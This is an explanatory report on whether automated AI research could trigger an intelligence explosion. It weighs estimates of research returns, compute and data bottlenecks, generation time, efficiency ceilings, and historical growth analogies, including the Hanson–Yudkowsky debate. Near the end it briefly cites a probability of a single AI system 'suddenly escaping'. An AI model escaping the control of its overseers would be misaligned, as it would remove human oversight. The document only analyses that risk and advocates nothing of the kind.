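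Catching up is also easier than advancing the frontier. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, trained this way, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the computing power. A laboratory at the frontier has no stronger model to copy, so estimates of r based on catch-up rates are probably too high for its efforts to improve its own best system.

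### Which way the errors push

New algorithms do not easily explain even a tenfold yearly gain. That rate would mean a millionfold improvement over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, two models with fairly similar designs. Some of the measured progress may instead come from larger computers.

Gundlach and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). According to Epoch AI, they trained an older type of neural network, the LSTM, and a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, at different scales. In small training runs, the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach the same performance. In runs 30 times larger, it needed 26 times as much. The apparent efficiency gain roughly quadrupled with scale, without any new invention. The researchers calculated that most of the progress since the LSTM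 came from the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data, both of which help more at larger scales.

Existing estimates of r attribute these gains to research effort, so they are too high. A laboratory with a fixed number of chips could not keep making such gains. The size of the correction is uncertain because Gundlach and colleagues ran only small experiments and extrapolated the results across about five orders of magnitude of computing power. Ho also points out that models kept improving in 2025 without much growth in training compute, which suggests that better data contributed a lot.

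Leaving out post-training makes estimates of r too low. Individual post-training techniques have often improved models as much as a five- to 30-fold increase in training compute would, and early reasoning models brought roughly a tenfold gain on some science and mathematics tests. Staff counts at the laboratories include the people who work on post-training, so estimates based on them include this research effort but leave out much of the progress it produced. Replacing threefold growth with Ho's tenfold would roughly double r, if the same research effort produced both.

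Errors in measuring research effort can bias estimates of r in either direction. Ho and Whitfill count papers and Chan and colleagues count authors, but both measures miss work outside language research that contributed to language models. For example, language models use residual connections, an idea that owes a lot to computer vision. The direction of the bias depends on whether the missing effort grew faster or slower than the effort counted. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than the companies, so adding it to the OpenAI figures would raise r. Paper counts also miss experiment compute, which has grown faster than staff, so adding it would lower r.

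Most estimates also use training efficiency, although the number of AI workers a laboratory can run depends on how efficiently it can run them. Better training produces more capable workers, so Chan and colleagues have to assume that a model trained with twice the effective computing power is worth exactly two of the old ones. If a more capable worker can do things that no number of weaker ones could, r is higher than estimated. But Ho and Whitfill suspect that gains in intelligence itself have been much slower than gains in efficiency, which would make r lower if progress means gains in intelligence. Using running efficiency also gives a lower r than the recent estimates for training, because its measured growth is slower.

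The shortcut of dividing one growth rate by another assumes steady progress. If efficiency gains were already speeding up because laboratories had recently expanded, the ratio underestimates r, because the extra effort has not yet had its full effect. Reasoning models may have been the start of such a speed-up, but the data are too poor to tell.

The error with the clearest evidence, confusing scale with software, makes estimates of r too high. Omitting post-training could make them too low by just as much. The evidence puts r somewhere around 1 but doesn't show whether it is above or below 1. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill similarly give about a 50% chance that the software feedback loop alone would make progress accelerate.

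### What an r close to 1 would mean

If r is only slightly above 1, progress accelerates too slowly to be called an explosion. At Tadepalli's central estimate of 1.07, with β = 1 and a first doubling of 4.5 months, each doubling takes 95% as long as the last, and progress would take about seven years to become ten times faster. Efficiency would have to rise more than 100-trillion-fold in that time, and physical limits might well stop it first. Chan and colleagues expect r to fall below 1 eventually because of such limits.

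Near this threshold, the one-off jump in research speed at full automation can matter more than r. Both worked examples leave out this jump and start from today's pace. If full automation immediately made research ten times faster, the laboratory with an r of 0.8 would finish its nine doublings in seven and a half months, compared with about 40 months at today's pace. Its progress would slow throughout but would still be almost three times as fast as today's at the end. If the model held that far, the pace would fall back to today's level only after efficiency had risen 100,000-fold.

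## Limits set by computing power, data and training time

The growth model treats research effort as a single quantity that doubles whenever the number of AI workers doubles. But an AI worker with an idea still needs chips to test it, often needs new data, and then has to wait for the training run to finish. Running more copies of the worker does not remove these limits.

### Trading researchers for chips

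How much a shortage of chips would slow an automated laboratory depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and experiment compute. Suppose every experiment occupies one researcher and 100 chips for a week. A laboratory with 1,000 chips can then use only ten researchers, so the elasticity is zero. Now suppose the laboratory always learns as much from a researcher's week of careful thought as from running 100 chips for a week. It could then close its data centre, hire more researchers and learn just as much, so the elasticity is infinite. In principle, enough AI workers could even simulate a training run by doing all its arithmetic in their heads, though they would need far more chips than the run itself.

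As with substitution between tasks, an elasticity below one imposes a ceiling. For a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips, the formula economists usually use puts it at:

maximum speed-up = (1/c)^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here σ (sigma) is the elasticity and c is the share of research spending that goes to computing power. The table assumes c is one half and shows how much faster research becomes as the workforce grows.

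| Elasticity (σ) | 100 times the workers | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 32 | 316 | None |

The laboratory here can't get more chips, so these speed-ups are lower than they would be if it could move money from researchers to experiments.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts economists' estimates of the elasticity between labour and capital at roughly 0.45 to 0.87, which would cap progress at between 2 and 100 times its present speed. Epoch AI had used a figure of 0.7 from American manufacturing to argue that a software-driven acceleration would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Forethought considers such figures a weak guide to AI research because they come from settings where the ratio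 of labour to capital varied about twofold, while full automation could change it by a factor of thousands. They also count extra workers but not smarter or faster ones. Estimates over longer periods tend to be closer to one, perhaps because companies reorganise production around whatever has become plentiful, which AI workers might do in weeks.

Forethought guesses that the elasticity is between 0.83 and 1. The guess relies partly on the intuition that unlimited talent would probably let a laboratory speed up research at least 10-fold, which would require a fairly high elasticity. It also assumes that computing power takes half of research spending. At two-thirds, which is closer to OpenAI's share, the maximum speed-up for an elasticity of 0.83 falls from 32-fold to about 8-fold. Forethought says the exact value within its range would hardly matter until labour had grown about 100,000-fold.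 Judging by the table, it would matter sooner, since 1,000 times the workers already make research 32 times faster at an elasticity of one but only 10 times faster at 0.83.

### Two opposite measurements

The first attempt to measure this elasticity at AI laboratories produced two incompatible answers. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and inferred the elasticity from how the laboratories responded to prices. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that decade, so laboratories that can easily substitute it for researchers should have used far more of it per researcher. If the relative price of computing power halves and a laboratory uses twice as much per researcher, the elasticity is one. If it uses four times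 as much, the elasticity is two, and if it keeps the old ratio, the elasticity is zero.

This method gives an elasticity of 2.58, so chips and researchers replace each other easily. But the calculation counts raw computing power, and an experiment that was informative for GPT-2 may reveal little about a model thousands of times larger. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the calculation, counting how many training runs a laboratory could afford at close to the size of its latest models. Such runs got more expensive over the decade because models grew faster than chips became cheaper. The new elasticity was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero (a negative value makes no sense in the model). In this version, adding researchers achieves nothing unless the number of large experiments also increases.

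If the elasticity is 2.58, runaway growth requires only that r be above 1, as the growth model already requires. If it is zero, runaway growth requires ideas to get easier to find as technology advances, in which case a fixed human staff could have set it off. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible.

Neither number is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on the computing power used for experiments, so they assumed that every laboratory in every year used a third as much for research as for training, a ratio they took from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. But final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing budget that year. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the share was 22.6% at the Chinese company MiniMax and 12.3% at its competitor Z.ai. Everything else, mostly experiments,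 therefore seems to cost several times as much as final training.

Using the wrong ratio would not affect the estimates if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. The assumption weakens the estimate near zero the most, because a constant ratio means that the number of large experiments a laboratory could run never changed. Whitfill and Wu accept that this could make the result badly wrong. The estimate of 2.58 also depends on how chip prices are calculated, and a different method lowers it to 0.89. Even at that value, which is below one, progress could still become about 30 times faster if computing power made up two-thirds of spending.

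### What researchers expect

For *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), Forethought asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to consider a scenario in which 30 AI copies replace each employee. Each copy is as skilled as the original and thinks 30 times as fast, so the company can do 900 times as much thinking. Computing power for experiments and training keeps growing at its recent pace, and the copies run on separate chips.

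The researchers guessed that AI progress would be 2 to 20 times faster, and stressed how unsure they were. In the formula behind the table, a 2-fold speed-up from 900 times the labour corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5, and a 20-fold speed-up to about 0.93. Their guesses are therefore consistent with nearly the whole range of economists' estimates. Forethought also found the five researchers through its professional networks, and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress. The interviews took place in March 2024, almost a year before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code.

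Most of the researchers named the running time of experiments as the main constraint, and one said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for chips. Small experiments stand to gain the most, because most of the effort goes into writing the code. Large ones would gain less, because teams usually find the bugs at a smaller scale first and already work hard to keep the chips busy. The researchers disagreed about the savings from better planning. One thought they would be large if AI prevented mistakes such as running an experiment that answers the wrong question.

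### Cheaper, smaller and better experiments

Even if researchers can't replace experiments, they can reduce the computing power each one needs. When algorithmic efficiency doubles, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given quality and run twice as many AI workers. Experiments and research labor then double together, so the elasticity between them no longer matters, and progress accelerates whenever r is above 1.

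This argument fails if an experiment has to be nearly as large as the laboratory's largest training run. Better algorithms improve the experiment and the large run equally, so the number of such experiments that fit on the chips stays the same. Forethought replies that algorithms kept improving over the past ten years even though the world could run far fewer of these experiments, because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips. That is good evidence against an elasticity of zero, but weaker evidence that large experiments are unimportant, since laboratories were adding researchers and total computing power throughout.

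How much computing power limits automated AI research depends heavily on how small an informative experiment can be. If results from runs a thousandth of full size apply reliably to full-size runs, a laboratory can do a thousand experiments with the computing power of one full-size run. Runs that were once at the frontier also become small relative to the computing power available. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates that one Microsoft data centre could do 23 training runs of GPT-4's size every month.

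Some methods work only at scale. One researcher Forethought interviewed gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-2, so a team that tested it only on small models could have rejected it. Similarly, the transformer's advantage over older networks grows with the size of the training run.

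Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals the computing power used for training multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, but quality counts only up to the level that the computing power can support. With 10 units of computing power, raising the quality of the algorithms from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until the laboratory has more chips. They also offer a more hopeful explanation of the evidence, that researchers found methods suited to large computers because companies kept building larger ones. Researchers with a fixed number of chips might look for different methods and find them.

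Choosing better experiments would help at any scale. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* defines research taste as the ability to pick the right experiment and treats it as a multiplier on computing power, since a laboratory whose experiments are twice as informative needs half as many. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as a company's best employee instead of its median one.

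Full automation only guarantees AI that chooses experiments as well as people do, so gains beyond the best human level would have to come from later improvements. Good judgement may also have a limit, because experimental results are noisy. Experienced researchers disagree about what is worth trying even in fairly clear cases. Anthropic built a test from 92 pairs of AI safety proposals, looking for cases where experts agreed, and still estimates that a human researcher would match the test's answers only 77% of the time.

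In practice, the stock of chips would keep growing. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that current trends in computing power can continue until 2030, and one interviewee expected an automated company to assign many of its AI workers to earn money for more chips. But large data centres take a long time to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* assumes in its projections that each tenfold increase in a laboratory's computing power adds a year to the lead time. If growth slows, a company might cut back experiments first, because it can keep enlarging its training runs for a year or two by taking chips from research.

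### Running out of text

Developers have trained language models mostly on text that people wrote and put on the internet. Training uses computing power most efficiently when the model and its training text grow together, so four times the computing power requires about twice as much text. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At that pace, the text needed to train a new model efficiently doubles every year, while the amount people write grows far more slowly.

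Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that about 300 trillion tokens of good public text exist. A developer that used 20 trillion tokens and doubled the amount every year would pass that total in four years. According to *AI Forecasting*, Villalobos and colleagues expected the text to run out between 2026 and 2032. It runs out sooner if companies train small models on extra text to make them cheaper to use.

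Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, including better filtering of web pages and the problem sets that companies buy for later training. If Millidge is right, an automated laboratory that improved only its code would miss much of what drove past progress. Better filtering probably gives a one-time gain, but companies can keep producing problem sets, and AI could do a growing share of that work.

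A shortage of human text matters much less when a computer can check the answer, because a laboratory can then use computing power to produce training data. Suppose a model solves a type of programming problem once in a hundred tries. It can try 1,000 times, run each program against a set of tests and keep the ten that pass. The next model learns from those ten solutions, succeeds more often and moves on to harder problems. The same method works in mathematics when software can verify proofs, and in much of AI research, because a laboratory can measure whether a change makes training faster or predictions more accurate.

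In medicine, a model can propose a thousand drugs in an afternoon, but finding out whether one of them prevents heart attacks takes thousands of patients and several years. A faster model increases the number of proposals but not the number of trial results. One of Forethought's interviewees named robotics, protein folding and the control of fusion reactors as other fields that need real-world data, and suggested using spare AI labour to build laboratories that produce physical results sooner.

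Much skilled work falls between programming and medicine in how easily its results can be checked. Judging a business plan or a novel doesn't require a clinical trial, but no program can do it reliably. Ord suspects that AI's performance may level off where automatic checks are missing. Models also lack training data on many things that people know from context or cannot put into words.

### Fast progress in some abilities

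An automated laboratory could keep getting better at AI research while its models improved only slowly at most other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which determine how much AI adds to the economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into research. Suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes three-quarters as long as the last but adds half as much to a model's medical skill. Efficiency would then grow faster and faster, while the model's medical skill would improve a third more slowly with each doubling.

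A measure of AI ability can become infinite while the ability itself remains limited. If AI succeeds at 90%, then 99%, then 99.9% of some set of tasks, the average number of tasks per failure rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000, and it becomes infinite at 100%. Ord notes that METR's time horizon, which expresses AI's ability as the length of task it can complete, behaves somewhat like this. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on tasks of that kind, but it might still learn slowly or lack originality.

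Progress in one narrow area can still spread to others. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI system trying only to raise its benchmark scores might discover algorithms that learn from far fewer examples, or that keep learning while in use. People already learn from much less text than AI systems do. Someone who hears and reads 50,000 words a day takes in fewer than 400 million in twenty years, roughly a millionth of the good public text, although people also learn by seeing and doing. Better learning algorithms would let researchers learn more from each clinical trial, but patients would take just as long to respond to treatment.

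### The length of a training run

Epoch AI found that the time spent training frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expects this growth to end around 2027, when runs reach roughly nine months, because longer runs don't pay. A company that wants a model by a certain date can start early and compute for longer, or start late with the better chips and algorithms that have appeared in the meantime. If these improve at a combined continuous rate g, the best length is 1/g. With algorithms improving threefold a year and chips giving 1.35 times more computing power per dollar, that comes to:

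1 / (ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

If full automation made algorithms improve ten times as fast, the best length for a training run would fall to about one month. A run that short would do only an eighth as much computing on the same chips, so the laboratory would accept a less thoroughly trained model in order to use new ideas sooner.

Adding chips can shorten a training run only up to a point, because the steps in a run must happen in order. The Microsoft data centre could do 23 GPT-4 training runs a month side by side, but all its chips together could not necessarily do one run in 31 hours.

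### Generation time

Ord uses the term "generation time" for how long one trip round the feedback loop takes. In AI research, this is the time from one AI system to the improved system that takes over its work. He compares the loop to a microphone that picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps. In AI research, each step can last months. The growth model doesn't include these steps, because in it every improvement speeds up research as soon as it is discovered.

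The time each generation takes determines whether growth can become infinite in finite time. For example, two laboratories might both start with a capability of 2. One squares its capability every generation, and each generation takes six months. The other adds only 1 per generation, but each generation takes half as long as the one before.

| Generation | Fixed generation time: months so far | Capability | Halving generation time: months so far | Capability |
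|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1st | 6 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| 2nd | 12 | 16 | 9 | 4 |
| 3rd | 18 | 256 | 10.5 | 5 |
| 4th | 24 | 65,536 | 11.3 | 6 |
| 5th | 30 | 4.3 billion | 11.6 | 7 |

With a generation time fixed at six months, growth is much faster than exponential. Capability doubles once in the first generation, twice in the second and four times in the third, so the doubling time approaches zero. But capability never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of generations fit before any given date and each multiplies capability by a finite amount. In the laboratory with the halving generation time, infinitely many generations fit into twelve months, and by then capability has passed every finite level, even though its growth looks much slower by comparison.

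Ord proves that infinite growth in finite time requires generation times that add up to a finite total and improvements that add up to an infinite one. Enormous improvements can't compensate for generation times that shrink too slowly. No company can train a model in a microsecond, so a real laboratory could follow the halving pattern only for a while. In the growth model's faster example, efficiency becomes infinite after 19 months only because the model leaves out generation time.

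### Between exponential and infinite growth

The growth model has no room for growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite. Once AI does the research, the model makes dA/dt proportional to A raised to the power 1 + λ − β, so A becomes infinite by some date whenever r is even slightly above 1. Ord gives an equation that falls between this and exponential growth:

dA/dt = A log A

The growth rate of A is now log A, which doubles whenever A is squared. A takes as long to rise from 10 to 100 as from 100 to 10,000, or from 10,000 to 100 million. The laboratory with the fixed generation time follows the same pattern.

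The equation could describe a workforce of A researchers who each become slightly more productive as the workforce grows, because they have more colleagues' results to build on. If individual productivity rises with the logarithm of the number of researchers, their total output is proportional to A log A. Ord admits that this pattern requires a narrow set of conditions, and that duplicated work or the growing difficulty of finding ideas could easily prevent it. A minimum generation time makes the pattern far more likely, because any laboratory whose improvements grow more than in proportion to its capability will then show growth of this kind.

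Early data are also hard to interpret. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, fitting the growth model to these figures would suggest that capability would become infinite by a definite date. But if the monthly growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points each month, capability would never become infinite.

Some loops of AI improvement don't include a full training run. Their length ranges from seconds, for an AI system rewriting the prompts and tools around a finished model, to decades, for replacing the machines that print chips. Ord expects the quickest loops to run out of improvements soon if the model inside them stays the same, and thinks generation time probably has a minimum. Growth would then speed up while generations shortened from human to machine speed, and settle at a steady exponential rate once they reached that minimum. If each generation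 improved on the last by 20%, capability would multiply by 1.44 a year with six-month generations and by about nine with one-month generations.

A minimum generation time could therefore stop progress from accelerating once it is already very fast. Ord points out that research at a steady ten times the human pace would still deliver a decade of progress every year. He suggests requiring companies to report their generation times, especially for the initial training on text and the later training on checkable tasks.

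### Ceilings on efficiency

Efficiency cannot keep rising forever on the same chips, however many generations there are. For some problems, mathematicians know the minimum amount of work required. For example, any program that sorts a million names by comparing them in pairs needs about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case, so a program that needs 37 million can at most double its efficiency.

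Nobody has found a minimum amount of computation for training a general-purpose AI model. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden use human learning as one guide to how far away the limits are. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, thirty years of learning take about 10²⁴ operations. GPT-4's training took roughly 20 times as many, and the largest models since then have used far more. Algorithms at least tens of times more efficient therefore seem possible. The brain isn't necessarily the best possible learner, though, and the estimate of its speed could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

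Better chips would raise the limit, but chips have physical limits too. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, while an H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, more than 200 million times as much. The room for improvement is smaller than that because one operation erases many bits. Ord expects that even the best possible silicon chip or neural network might fall well short of what physics allows. An AI system could also stall much earlier, for instance because it had become too complicated to improve.

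A laboratory might get little warning that it is approaching a limit on efficiency. In the standard equation for growth that levels off, the growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the maximum has been reached. If efficiency can rise about 1,000-fold in total, or ten doublings, growth is still at 94% of its original rate after six doublings, 75% after eight and 50% after nine.

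## Which historical comparisons apply

No laboratory has fully automated its research, so there is no record of how fast such a laboratory grows. Anyone using history to estimate this has to choose a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to learn from. The choice affects the estimate, just as an insurer's price for a new driver depends on whether the insurer looks at accidents among drivers of the same age, in the same town or with the same car.

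Forecasts for full automation depend almost entirely on which historical cases are used for comparison. Modern industries and research fields suggest slow change, since none of the fields that Bloom and colleagues measured doubled its research effort much faster than every eight years. Over the very long run, however, the growth rate of the whole economy has jumped a few times.

Debate seldom moves people between the two views. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, and 80 AI experts how likely the world economy was to grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. The median superforecaster said 5% and the median expert 25%. After the groups read each other's arguments, the superforecasters' median fell to 2.5% and the experts' stayed at 25%. In a follow-up, 22 people each spent 20 to 80 hours learning to summarise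 their opponents' case to the opponents' satisfaction, and their forecasts still didn't converge. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) concludes that the arguments on both sides are weak, so people keep starting beliefs formed over a lifetime from evidence mostly unrelated to AI.

### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) modelled the world's total output over the past two million years. He found that it was described well by a few long periods of exponential growth, or "modes", each with a constant doubling time. Each new mode is more than a hundred times faster than the one before. For comparison, he added the growth of the largest animal brains before humans.

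| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Speed-up over previous mode | Total growth during the mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | Unknown | About 65,000-fold (brain size) |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 150-fold | 480-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC | 250-fold | 190-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 140-fold | Over 580-fold by 2000 |

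If the next jump were as large as one of the earlier jumps, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson thought the next one might come within a century.

In Hanson's account, fast-growing sectors nearly always slow down once the size of the economy limits them. Very rarely, a sector transforms the economy so much that the rest of it starts to grow at that sector's pace. Science may have done this. The number of scientific journals was already doubling about every 15 years after 1750, when world output took about a century to double. By the late twentieth century, world output was also doubling every 15 years. AI's recent growth fits both patterns, so AI could transform the economy in this way, or it could slow down when it runs short of money and electricity.

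The forecast rests on very few cases. Human economies have changed mode twice, and Hanson gets a third jump only by counting brain size, which doesn't measure output. His results also depend heavily on how he combines the modes. In the version above, which he prefers, modes can complement or replace one another. A simpler version adds four exponentials and fits the data almost equally well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%. It gives a next doubling time of anywhere from 18 days to four years.

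Hanson tested both versions using only data up to 1900. The simpler version predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold, while the preferred version predicted 22-fold. According to the preferred version, growth should since have been climbing towards almost 12% a year, which is a doubling time of 6.3 years, but world output has continued to grow by only about 3% a year.

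Even the odds of another jump depend on whether time is measured in years or in doublings of output. Two changes of mode in about 7,000 years imply roughly a 3% chance per century. Measured in doublings, hunting lasted for 8.9 and farming for 7.6, while industry had already passed 9.2 by 2000, so by this measure the next mode is overdue. In another abstract of the paper, Hanson writes that the pattern "weakly suggests" a faster mode, which seems about right. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* draws a similarly modest conclusion from what it calls an ignorance perspective. Growth has sped up a great deal before, so someone who trusts no theory of why it did should still give some probability to it happening again.

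### Population and the supply of ideas

The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, offered a reason for the long acceleration. An invention costs no more to make when many people will use it, so a larger population can support more inventors to everyone's benefit. For most of history, better technology also let the land feed more people. More people had more ideas, and more ideas fed more people. Kremer's model therefore predicts that population grows in proportion to its own size:

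growth rate of population = c × population

Here c is a constant. Each time the population doubles, its growth rate doubles too, and the next doubling takes half as long. Kremer found that this held over most of history.

He also compared societies that lost contact with each other when the seas rose after the last ice age. By 1500 the Old World, which had started with the most land and people, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas and then Australia. Tasmania had fewer tools than the mainland, and the people of tiny Flinders Island had died out. This is better evidence than a fitted curve because each society developed separately. But there are only five of them, and they differed in more than population, since Eurasia also had more plants and animals that people could domesticate.

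Kremer's feedback loop closely resembles the one in the growth model for automated AI research, with people in place of AI workers. The human loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. World population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1%, even as the world has become much richer. Full automation would restore the loop within one field. Kremer's work therefore supports the idea of an explosion better than Hanson's curve does, because it supplies a testable mechanism. However, it can't show whether ideas in AI get harder to find too quickly for the loop to accelerate.

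Taking such a curve literally has led to one famous mistake. In a 1960 paper in *Science*, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar equation to population data and calculated that the world's population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The actual population on that date was a little over eight billion.

The data behind these comparisons are poor. By the usual estimates, world population doubled about every 570 years between 1000 BC and AD 1, but only about every 1,560 years in the following millennium, although the theory predicts faster growth. One published estimate for 5000 BC is about eight times as high as the others. Hanson's output figures also add little independent evidence to Kremer's population figures, because they come from the economist Brad De Long, who calculated early output from population by assuming that most people lived near subsistence.

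Ben Garfinkel argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that these numbers can't establish that growth accelerated steadily before the Industrial Revolution, and that a single jump around that time fits them about as well. As Holden Karnofsky explains in *A note on historical economic growth*, everyone agrees that growth has been far faster in the past two centuries than before. The disagreement is over whether it built up continuously or a new mode of growth appeared. If it built up continuously, the steady growth of the past century is an anomaly, though David Roodman of Open Philanthropy points out that earlier slowdowns each ended in a burst of innovation. If growth comes in modes, a steady century is normal and doesn't help predict when the next jump will come.

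### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

Hanson could accept an economy that doubles in weeks and still reject the idea that one AI project would suddenly leave everyone else behind. He debated that idea with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and in person in 2011. Yudkowsky's institute published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for a very rapid, self-driven rise in one system's ability.

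Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how innovation works. Hanson thinks most progress comes from many small improvements. He told AI Impacts, in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, that academic progress isn't "lumpy" in any field, judging by how often researchers cite each paper, so AI is unlikely to arrive without warning. Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights to matter far more. His favourite example was the human brain, which has much the same design as a chimpanzee's but enabled humans to reach the Moon. Hanson credited that achievement mainly to culture, because humans can copy one another's discoveries and chimpanzees mostly can't.

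Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether a project could keep its gains to itself. Hanson expected AI developers to behave like other firms, which buy one another's tools, hire one another's staff and copy what works, so that improvements made anywhere help everyone. Yudkowsky thought that an AI system able to improve itself would have little need to trade, and that its discoveries might be useless to a rival with a different design.

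Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about what a real attempt at self-improvement showed. In the 1960s Douglas Engelbart led a laboratory that built computer tools, including the mouse, and planned to use each new tool to build better ones. Hanson pointed out that the laboratory never raced ahead of the world, even though its tools were excellent and eventually spread widely. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's project was not recursive enough. A mouse speeds up a small part of an engineer's work but doesn't improve the engineer's brain, which does the hard part. An AI system that redesigned its own thinking would improve the part that does the designing, and Yudkowsky held that no company or economy had ever done that.

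Full automation fits Yudkowsky's description better than Engelbart's laboratory did, but a process without precedent isn't necessarily explosive. In his later essay *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky treated the question as one of returns, meaning how much extra ability a system gains by investing its present ability in improving itself. The published estimates of r are attempts to measure something similar, and they fall on both sides of the threshold.

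Yudkowsky found support for his view in AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that taught itself the game in 2017 and after three days overtook the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Hanson replied that success at one narrow task is little evidence of a general ability to do many different ones. Yudkowsky later wrote that deep learning had advanced faster and earlier than even he had argued in 2008. He now makes his confident prediction about AI well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann, and he is less sure about weaker AI. Full automation requires only AI that matches human researchers, which could fall below that level.

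Hanson has kept to his position. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes him as expecting a transition of about a decade sometime in the next few centuries, after which the world economy may double every few months or faster. He puts the chance of a single AI system suddenly escaping at much less than 1%. *What are reasonable AI fears* quotes his argument that very lumpy advances, technologies that improve abilities broadly, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long are each rare, and that a technology with all three features would be rarer still.

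Events so far count against parts of both views. Several large companies with billions of dollars in chips have stayed close together at the frontier, as Hanson's picture of shared progress would suggest. But their models came from training one general design on enormous amounts of text, which is closer to Yudkowsky's expectation than to a slow accumulation of specialised tools. Hanson told AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. That estimate looks very hard to defend in a year when AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

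The two men also argued mainly about whether one project would pull ahead of the others. If five companies automated their research in the same year and copied one another's discoveries, the whole field could accelerate without limit even if Hanson were right about how innovation spreads.

### The case for continuity

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, compare AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI "normal", a term they apply even to transformative technologies. Electric motors eventually transformed manufacturing, but factories took about forty years to benefit much, because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise work around the motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI will also spread through the economy only as fast as people can adapt, and more slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

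This comparison is persuasive for hospitals and power stations but weak for AI laboratories, which can use a better model in their own research within days. Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments applies to the laboratories directly. AI researchers have often crowded around fashionable ideas, and most neglected neural networks for decades. Research on citations across many subjects suggests that new ideas have more difficulty gaining recognition in fields that publish more papers. A vast AI workforce could therefore produce more results without changing direction any more often. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI might accelerate its own development without limit, but they think a gradual increase in automation is more likely than a single moment of take-off.

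The technologist Ramez Naam has long argued that machines designing machines would be less of a break from the past than it sounds. Vinding (2020), in *When Machines Improve Machines*, cites his observation that engineers already use the latest technology to design the next. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger even to sustain itself. As a rough illustration, suppose a loop at a fifth of the necessary strength turns a 10% gain in AI into a further 2%, then 0.4%, and so on. The gains would level off at a total of 12.5%.

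Noah Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarises Naam's reasons: AI can automate only short stretches of the research process, each gain in its ability buys less additional speed, and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more chips and money. Naam also saw no sign that progress was accelerating, but METR later reported, in November, that progress at Anthropic had sped up, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The rest of Naam's argument doesn't depend on that claim. Smith also cites the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who accept that progress has accelerated but find that each step has cost more than the last.

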